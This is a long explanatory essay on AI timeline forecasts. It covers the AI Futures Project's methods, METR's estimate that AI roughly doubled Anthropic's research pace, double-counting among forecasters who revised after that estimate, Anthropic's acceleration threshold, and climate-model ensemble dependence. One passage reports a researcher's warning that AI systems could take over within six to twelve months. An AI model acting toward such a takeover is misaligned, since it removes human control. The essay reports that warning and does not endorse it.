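The doubling time came mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but if they now exaggerate more than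 before, the estimate is too short. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who believed progress was slower.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4 (Anthropic's survey) | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 (top of METR's range) | May 2029 |
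| Uplift today of 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The full AI Futures Model implies a median required uplift of 32. Kokotajlo used 20 because the full model leaves out that AI systems can get coding done even if they do it less efficiently than people.

In the full version, the uplift also accelerates as AI systems take over the last coding tasks, and the growth of computing power can change over time. This version uses today's uplift and its doubling time to determine how capable an AI system must be to qualify as an Automated Coder, then simulates progress to estimate when AI systems will reach that level.

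The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests of AI models into one scale. The AI Futures Project extends this relationship and guesses how much the company would be earning when the Automated Coder arrives. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the project expected a slowdown and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold. At sixfold growth, a tenfold higher revenue requirement delays the date by about 15 months. Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, for instance when a company devotes more of its computing power to serving customers.

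Each author weighted the three methods and combined them in a mixture. Uplift got the most weight because its threshold is the least uncertain. At steady growth rates, doubling the threshold delays the forecast by four or five months under any of the methods, but the plausible thresholds for uplift lie within a small factor of each other. By contrast, Lifland's 80% interval in 2025 for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years.

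### What the authors made of the agreement

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters before seeing the resulting dates. He therefore accepted the forecasting model's result and slightly reduced its uncertainty.

He also moved it one month earlier because of a fourth check. The group had compared events with its 2025 scenario and judged that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

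The other two authors adjusted in the opposite direction. Lifland again moved his forecast later to allow for unknown errors, though by less than in 2025, because the group had tested the new forecasting model more thoroughly. He also thought that a shortage of training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead, a newer author, found the model's output too confident. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead cut the first to 60% and the second to 80%, which nearly doubled the chance that coding will still need people in 2035.

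| All-things-considered forecast, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of these dates are based on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a law or an agreement slowed it down, they would all be too early.

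A mixture of forecasts that agree is no narrower than the forecasts themselves, so Kokotajlo had to add his extra confidence by hand. By narrowing the mixture, he treated the methods as at least partly separate evidence.

### How separate the evidence was

The methods start from different data. METR's errors in timing human workers don't affect Anthropic's revenue, and a change in Anthropic's prices doesn't affect how well an AI model does on METR's tasks. If Anthropic's staff overstate how much their own tools help them, only the uplift method is directly affected. The agreement also eases the worry that the guess for the horizon required for an Automated Coder was wildly wrong, since neither of the new methods needs that guess.

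After this first step, the methods have much in common. Each one yields a level of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A single simulation of how effective compute will grow then gives the date for each level. The revenue method uses a capabilities index, but it depends on the same simulation because the index is a rescaled logarithm of effective compute inside the forecasting model. If a shortage of chips or money slows the growth of effective compute in 2027, all three dates will be too early.

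The August update corrected one such shared weakness by removing an assumption from the simulation. The simulation had assumed that today's rate of progress was what people would achieve without AI assistance, which would have made the predicted dates too early as AI began to speed up research.

Much of the evidence also came from one company, Anthropic. Its staff supplied the surveys behind the uplift trend, its sales had set the recent pace of revenue growth, and its AI models had produced the long time horizons that METR measured in 2026. One unusually good year at Anthropic would raise all three trends.

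Finally, one person, Kokotajlo, chose the parameters for all three methods. He did so without looking at the resulting dates, which is good practice. But he had published a median of mid-2028 only four months earlier, and someone who has spent years on the question can roughly predict the date that a five-month doubling time will produce. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously drawn towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift formula before setting his own uplift parameters. The fourth check is no more independent, because the same group wrote the scenario and graded it partly using its own uplift estimates.

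### What three matching dates are worth

Suppose that the three methods are equally good and unbiased, and that each typically misses by 15 months. That is roughly the standard deviation implied by the 39 months between Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates. If the errors are independent, averaging the three methods cuts the standard deviation by 42%, to just under 9 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the variance of the average is

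s²(1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7) = 0.8s²

and the standard deviation falls by only about 11%, to 13.4 months. The three methods are then worth 1.25 independent ones.

Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.7 is an assumption. But the closeness of the dates suggests that the errors are correlated, because independent methods that each miss by 15 months would seldom give such close dates. The last column of the table shows how often all three dates would fall within six months of one another if the errors were normally distributed.

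| Error correlation | Reduction in standard deviation | Chance of three dates within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 58% |

If a reader initially thought these three correlations were equally likely, learning that the dates fall within six months of one another should raise the probability they give the highest correlation from one in three to about three in four. A closer match would raise it further. The match could also be due to luck, or to the methods being more accurate than their author believes, but no outcome is yet available to support the second explanation.

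The authors' adjustments are consistent with the methods being correlated. Kokotajlo called the methods independent, but treating them that way would have cut the standard deviation by two-fifths. He described his forecast as only slightly more confident, which matches a reduction of about a tenth. Lifland and Halstead were more cautious because they expected errors that no correlation between the three methods would capture, such as a factor missing from the simulation that all three use. The history of the 2025 forecast supports their caution.

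The three authors disagreed far more than Kokotajlo's three methods did. They used the same forecasting model and the same three methods, but their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. The gap lasted until November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they all expected the automation of AI research in 2027. In August, an equal mixture of their forecasts gave about a 66% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, while Kokotajlo's forecast alone gave just under 90%. The 66% is the better figure to quote from the August update, with the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development. It deserves low confidence because all three authors ran the same simulation and relied heavily on one company's results.

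## November 2026: many forecasters revise after one estimate

The AI Futures Project authors' forecasts moved closer together in November 2026, largely because of one new estimate. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Several other prominent forecasters also announced earlier dates that month. Someone who saw only the new dates could easily have taken them for separate warnings.

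### How METR reached its estimate

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not themselves test Anthropic's unreleased AI models.

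The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's AI models, including several unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each AI model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave quite different estimates.

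| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal AI models | 1.7 |
| AI models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Most of the alternatives in the last row fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its AI models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

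*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's published graph and finds that it is also consistent with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A forecaster who extends the trend should not assume another such jump.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's interval, and METR did not give a probability for it in its conclusion, so readers have to guess how likely the true figure is to fall outside it.

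METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. METR said its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if the index's focus on checkable tasks exaggerates the gains. It could be too low if AI is automating more of the research than the scores yet reflect.

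Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Because of the redactions, outside forecasters had to take the central estimate largely on trust.

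### Who revised, and what they forecast

The AI Futures Project published its update five days later. Its main milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed development. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change, although they also mention other evidence.

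The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, reports only a minor change of view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Anthropic had estimated six weeks earlier that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, and Mowshowitz had already made the major revisions. In a later post, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under".

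That post also describes new predictions by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a prominent reaction to METR's report. Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. As Mowshowitz summarises it, this is a warning about what could happen, so it cannot be compared directly with a median date for a capability. Christiano calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

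The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also greatly changed his forecast, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), but a major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil still held a much later date on 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

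| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | Median of about 2030 | Median in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | – | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
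| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | – | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | – | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | Superintelligence; in November, AI that matches the best experts in every field | At least the better part of a decade away | By 2030 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | – | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
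| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | – | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | – | Median of 2040 |

Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project sound further apart than they are. "Likely" could mean 55%, and "not so far under" 50% could mean 45%. Erdil disagrees with the project more. Its lowest figure for AI that outperforms top experts is 35% before 2028, well above Erdil's 20% for a similar milestone, even though Erdil's period is a year longer.

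### From METR's estimate to 2027

To use METR's result, the AI Futures Project needed the part of the speed-up that came from AI. It settled on 1.7. One gets about the same figure by taking the index's growth of 1.9 times and crediting AI with 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the group's August forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The group therefore kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate and looked at when they reached the milestone. It also tried several simpler calculations.

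| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| August forecasting model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent progress in research judgement continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's help per index point continues | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs keeps rising | Late 2027 |
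| Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

As in August, several of the methods rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work. The date from Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can sustain runaway progress, which is a large part of what people disagree about. One useful difference between the methods is that most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late.

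The filter assumes the speed-up reached 1.7. Suppose a forecaster instead starts from the August model's 4% probability that it did, and thinks a report like METR's would be ten times as likely if it had as if it had not. The odds then rise from 1:24 to 10:24, a probability of only 29%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely.

A good objection to this calculation is that the 4% came from a forecasting model that may have been wrong. The AI Futures Project looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. If the old model was too pessimistic about automation, a forecaster should give the new estimate more weight. But the filtered date of February 2027 comes from the same model, and from a small and unusual set of its simulations, so the surprise is also a reason to trust that date less.

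With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old overall pace implies a speed-up from AI of 1.24 to 2.6. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The bottom of METR's range is consistent with Greenblatt's expectation, but the top is far above what any of the August forecasts allowed for.

### Counting the evidence

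Forecasters who revise together may be responding to the same evidence rather than copying one another. Everyone who takes strong evidence seriously should revise when it appears, and a group whose dates stayed scattered afterward would be harder to trust. METR had data that outsiders had never seen, and its estimate was well above what many of them expected, so it is reasonable for several people to make large revisions in the same week.

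Readers make a mistake if they treat each revision as separate evidence. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, and thinks that METR's estimate should triple the odds. The probability rises to 43%. If the reader instead triples the odds once for each of four forecasters who revised because of that estimate, the probability rises to 95%, and the extra 52 points come entirely from counting METR's estimate four times.

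One way to spot this is to ask which forecasts would change if the estimate were wrong. If METR lowered its figure to 1.3, the AI Futures Project would move its dates back, and so would anyone else who had relied on the figure. The redactions make such a shared error harder to find, because forecasters who have not seen the evidence cannot catch METR's mistakes.

The revisions are still useful because people who have studied the question for years can help readers understand what a doubled pace implies, and they may interpret the same estimate differently. Their interpretations are only partly independent, though. For example, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's estimate implies much earlier dates than most outsiders had forecast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. In the post,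 Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

Cotra's argument appears to include a separate check. AI progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, AI must more than double the rate at which algorithms improve to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a factor of two to three. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple economic model their labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as progress accelerates, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their own work had sped up by a factor of about twelve.

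The match is less impressive when the same calculation is applied to METR's range. If algorithms normally account for half of progress and AI for all of the acceleration, a pace 1.3 times the old one requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to speed up by a factor of about 2.6. For a pace three times the old one, those factors are 5 and 25. Almost any poll result would have matched some value in that range. The polls were emoji votes on Slack, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

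Mowshowitz's small revision, by contrast, illustrates that someone who already believed Anthropic's earlier statements had less to learn from METR, because both drew on the company's internal data. For that reader, the main news was that an outside group had looked at the data and broadly agreed. This check is useful because a company preparing to sell shares might be tempted to exaggerate its progress, but it is less useful than a second measurement.

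Patel's change of mind is the best candidate for separate evidence, because results in mathematics do not depend on Anthropic's index or on METR's judgement. But mathematical proofs and the well-specified tasks behind METR's estimate both have answers that people or programs can check. Forecasts based on either assume that progress on such problems carries over to choosing research directions. If it carries over poorly, Patel and the AI Futures Project will both have been too early.

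Erdil's forecast shows that early dates were not the only possible response in November, but it is also a single forecast. A reader should count METR's estimate once, add some weight for the progress in mathematics, and use the different interpretations to gauge how much the evidence leaves open. Together, these might equal one and a half or two independent pieces of evidence, though that figure is a judgement, and it is certainly lower than the number of people who announced new dates.

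### What happened to the range

METR's range has large consequences for any date. Suppose that a certain AI capability needs three more years of progress at the old pace, starting in November 2026, and that the new pace stays constant:

time needed = 3 years / speed-up

| Speed-up | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.3 years | Early 2029 |
| 2 | 1.5 years | Spring 2028 |
| 3 | 1 year | November 2027 |

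The dates span 16 months even though the calculation treats the amount of progress needed as known exactly, when it is usually a guess. If the capability needed five years of progress at the old pace instead of three, the range would be 1.7 to 3.8 years. Further acceleration would bring all the dates forward.

The shortest versions of the news left out much of this uncertainty. The summary at the top of KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* gives no range and does not mention that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks. It also confuses speed with acceleration when it describes Anthropic as "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". METR had estimated that the pace doubled, not that the pace was increasing twice as quickly.

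The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 under the heading "Pace of progress has doubled". Using that interval in the sum would give a span of 11 months instead of 16. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) has "double the speed" in its headline but reports the range of 1.3 to 3 and calls the estimate very uncertain. A short summary could include both the estimate and the range in one sentence: "METR's best estimate is about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or three times."

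### A threshold met on expected progress

The difference between slightly less and slightly more than twice the old pace mattered formally for Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

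In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

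No published evidence is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Suppose, for illustration, that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has an 80% chance of containing the true speed-up, with two as its midpoint on a ratio scale. Then there is a 50% chance that the pace has at least doubled. But METR and the policy use different baselines. If Anthropic's fastest earlier sustained rate was 10% higher than its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, the chance of having reached the threshold falls to a little under 40%.

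Anthropic announced its decision in documents for its planned share sale. Early in November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on observations of current AI models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic had judged in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report concerns one model, while the filing concerns the company's expected progress.

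It makes sense for a warning threshold to include expected progress. Test scores lag behind research, and a company that waited for a clearly measured doubling could already be using the next AI models to build their successors. But a forecast can then trigger the decision, so readers need to know how confident the company is in it. Anthropic's sentence gives neither a probability nor a date by which the company expects the doubling to be visible. Without them, nobody will be able to tell later whether the forecast was well calibrated.

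The announcement also only weakly confirms METR's estimate. Anthropic can see the evidence it redacted, so its opinion is better informed than an outside forecaster's. But METR had used Anthropic's data, and Anthropic's central estimate had been close to two since August. A reader who has already counted METR's assessment should not count the announcement as a second measurement.

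## Climate projections: separating likelihood from confidence

Anthropic's announcement about its threshold gave neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has used separate scales for likelihood and confidence since its 2007 report. It needs both partly because its projections come from an ensemble of related models, which may agree as much because they share code as because they reflect knowledge of the climate.

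A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and sea ice. Research institutions run their models with the same assumed emissions and submit the results to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the IPCC draws on. Climate scientists call this collection an "ensemble of opportunity" because nobody designs it and it contains whatever the institutions with enough money and interest send in.

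### Family trees

Few institutions have the resources to write a whole climate model, so many use an atmosphere or ocean component from another institution's model. They also share parameterisations, which are simplified formulas for processes too small for a model's grid, such as cloud formation. Developers then tune the uncertain parameters until the model matches observations, often the same ones other developers use. Two models tuned in this way can simulate similar present-day climates and still respond very differently to more carbon dioxide.

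Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed how climate models are related without looking at their code. They measured how similarly the models' temperature or rainfall varied over space and time, then built a family tree by grouping the most similar models first and joining those groups afterward. Models from one institution sat close together, as did models with the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the next generation matched observations better, but that most of its models were strongly tied to their predecessors, so a new round of CMIP is not an independent sample.

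Kuma and colleagues later built a tree from the code itself. It covers 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP, according to the science magazine Eos, and they fall into 12 main families.

Some similarity between models is harmless. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out that all good models should agree about processes that observations have settled, and that two models shouldn't be counted as dependent just because both use the standard equations of fluid motion. Dependence matters when the evidence leaves several options open and developers all choose the same one.

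### How many models are there?

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as air temperature, rainfall and cloud cover, averaged over 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's error in each quantity across the globe, then correlated the maps between pairs of models. The correlations averaged roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

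They then removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models, and estimated how many independent models would contain as much information as the remainder. One method gave about 9 and the other about 7.5. When they left the common error in, the second method gave 3 to 4.

The lower figure is more relevant to the accuracy of the average, because averaging can't remove the common error. Even that figure is generous. The second method uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the models' variation follows each of several separate patterns:

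effective number = (sum of eigenvalues)²/(sum of squared eigenvalues)

If every pair of n models has the same correlation r, the eigenvalues add up to n and their squares to n + n(n − 1)r². The formula then becomes

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r²)

The formula for the effective number based on the accuracy of the average uses r where the eigenvalue method uses r². Since r lies between zero and one, the eigenvalue method gives a higher number for the same correlation.

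| Correlation among 24 models | Effective number from eigenvalues | Effective number from the accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

An effective number of three to four, calculated from eigenvalues, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, the 24 models are equivalent to about two independent ones. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore say which of these two measures it is.

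Obvious duplicates explain little of this. Pennell and Reichler identified several pairs of models from the same institution or with shared code, but dropping one model from each of six such pairs raised the effective number of the remaining models by less than 10%. Similarities ran through the whole ensemble. But their study concerns the present climate, and models that make similar errors in simulating it may not share errors about future warming.

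The error correlation expected of independent models also depends on the quantity being simulated. Suppose two perfect climate models simulate the temperature of a single decade. Each has its own chance fluctuations, and so does the real climate. The real climate's fluctuation is part of both models' errors and supplies half of each error's variance, so the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Abramowitz and colleagues cite two research groups that proposed this value for independent models. For averages over long periods, chance fluctuations mostly disappear, and the errors of independent models should have a correlation near zero.

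### Weighting the models

CMIP users have traditionally given every model one vote. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed giving less weight to models that match observations badly and to models that duplicate others. Before scaling so that all the weights add up to one, the weight of model i is

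wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Here Dᵢ is the model's distance from the observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The constant σ_D sets how quickly the weight falls with poor performance, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. The denominator is about one for a model with no close relatives and about two for a model with one exact copy, so the two identical models share the weight that one would have had.

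The table shows the formula applied to four invented models. A and its copy are identical, and every other pair is 0.8 apart. The constant σ_S is 0.5, the value Knutti and colleagues used for the Arctic.

| Model | Distance from observations | Equal weights | Weight with σ_D = 0.37 | Weight with σ_D = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 25% | 26% | 23% |
| Copy of A | 0.4 | 25% | 26% | 23% |
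| B | 0.4 | 25% | 45% | 40% |
| C | 0.7 | 25% | 4% | 14% |

B gets almost as much weight as A and its copy together. C's weight depends heavily on σ_D, which no objective rule determines. Knutti and colleagues chose σ_D by treating each climate model in turn as the truth and predicting its future from the others. With σ_D at 0.37, the 5–95% ranges contained the "true" outcome about 90% of the time, as they should. But with only one model per institution, the same test gave a σ_D of 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider.

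Climate models differ widely on September sea ice in the Arctic. Some have almost none today, and others have more in 2100 than the Arctic has now, so giving them equal weight is hard to defend. In one study, the weighted models projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100 under moderate emissions, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion.

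The formula has several limits:

- Someone has to choose which observations count, and a model that simulates sea ice well may be poor at rainfall.
- Two independent models that both come close to reality also come close to each other, so the formula may wrongly treat them as relatives.
- A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the models, even if all of them are wrong in the same direction.

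Knutti and colleagues therefore ask anyone who weights models to publish the unweighted result too. If the choice of observations, period or constants changes the result much, the weighting is probably too aggressive.

### Choosing a subset and testing the choice

A simpler remedy is to leave some models out. Abramowitz and colleagues recommend using one model per institution as a general-purpose rule, as long as the user also removes near-copies from different institutions and keeps models from the same institution that really differ. The rule needs no statistics, but it only deals with duplicates, which were a small part of the problem that Pennell and Reichler measured. Using one language model per company would be even less effective, since the best models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

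Selecting climate models by skill can make projections worse. Abramowitz and colleagues describe work by Nadja Herger and others in which subsets chosen only for their performance could do worse than subsets chosen at random. Later work by the same group, summarised in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, found that choosing models for their performance on one variable worsened the results for other variables and made the uncertainty ranges too narrow. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset predicted temperature significantly better than the full ensemble.

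Abramowitz and colleagues therefore advise against weighting or selecting models unless the method has been tested successfully on data it was not fitted to. One way to do this is to fit the weights to part of the historical record and check them on the rest. But good observations often go back no more than 60 years, and a rough rule is to have ten data points per model.

The other test treats each model in turn as the truth, as Knutti and colleagues did. It works for the distant future because the "true" model's future is known. Herger's group used it to compare two ways of choosing a subset of models. Models chosen for their average temperature over 1956 to 2013 also did well in the simulated 21st century, while those chosen for their temperature trend over the same years fitted the past but lost their advantage later.

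This is a reason to be cautious about ranking AI forecasts by how well they fit the recent trend. AI forecasters could run the same test on the four curves fitted to METR's data by generating artificial time horizons from one curve and checking whether a mixture of the other three covers its future. If the saturating curve generated the data, the mixture of growing curves would fail badly. Passing the test would prove little, though, because errors shared by all the models make them resemble one another more than they resemble reality. A method can therefore predict every model in the ensemble and still miss the real outcome.

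### Does agreement confirm a projection?

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined three ways in which agreement among climate models might be evidence in its own right. She found that the models of the time did not meet the conditions for any of them.

When all the models agree on a hypothesis, it is probably true if at least one of them is probably right about it. That would follow if the ensemble covered all the plausible ways of building a model or had a long record of success on similar questions. An ensemble of opportunity, which consists of whatever models are available, doesn't cover all of those ways, and projections for 2100 have no long record of success.

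Agreement among models should raise confidence substantially only if it is much more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose the models would agree 90% of the time if a hypothesis were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because they simplify clouds in the same way. Someone who started at 50% confidence should then move only to 60% after seeing them agree. If the models would agree on a false hypothesis only 5% of the time, the same observation would justify about 95%. The dispute is largely about how probable agreement on a false hypothesis is, which nobody can determine from the ensemble alone.

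The last argument is that agreement between models might make a claim more secure. If one model's assumptions turned out to be wrong, the others would still support the claim, as long as they didn't make the same wrong assumption.

One reply is that scientists rely on varied evidence as well as agreement between models. They look at a group of models that share a causal core, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases, but differ in other respects. On this view, the models' agreement helps to confirm the core if they reproduce past warming and separate evidence supports their individual parts. Such evidence includes laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, which do not depend on how any model represents clouds.

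This reply is strong for the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming, but weaker for how much warming they cause, which depends on clouds and other processes that the models represent in similar and uncertain ways. Parker's conclusion is about hypotheses concerning the future, so it and this reply can both be right.

The philosopher Corey Dethier accepts that agreement among models is generally an unreliable sign of confirmation, but argues that its reliability depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Suppose one hypothesis puts warming between 2 and 4 °C and another puts it between 2.5 and 3.5 °C. Both can be true, and ten models that all project 3 °C do little to help a scientist choose which range to state. Agreement is more informative when only one of the hypotheses can be true, such as when one holds that human emissions caused most of the recent warming and the other holds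 that they did not.

Most disputes about AI dates are of the first kind. If three methods all give 2028, their agreement can count against the view that the milestone is decades away. It is much weaker evidence about whether the 90% range should end in 2030 or 2035, which is often what a planner needs to know. AI forecasters also have no equivalent of the laboratory measurements, so they gain less from appealing to variety of evidence.

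### The two scales

In the IPCC's 2007 report, one working group relied mainly on the likelihood scale and another combined likelihood and confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). The confidence scale was easy to mistake for a second likelihood scale because it was also numerical, with "very high confidence" meaning at least a nine in ten chance of being correct.

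Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, separated them more clearly. Each likelihood term covers a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
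| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely. Authors may also use "extremely likely" for at least 95%, "more likely than not" for more than 50% and "extremely unlikely" for at most 5%. Under the guidance, authors who know enough should preferably give a full distribution or a numerical range instead of these words. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

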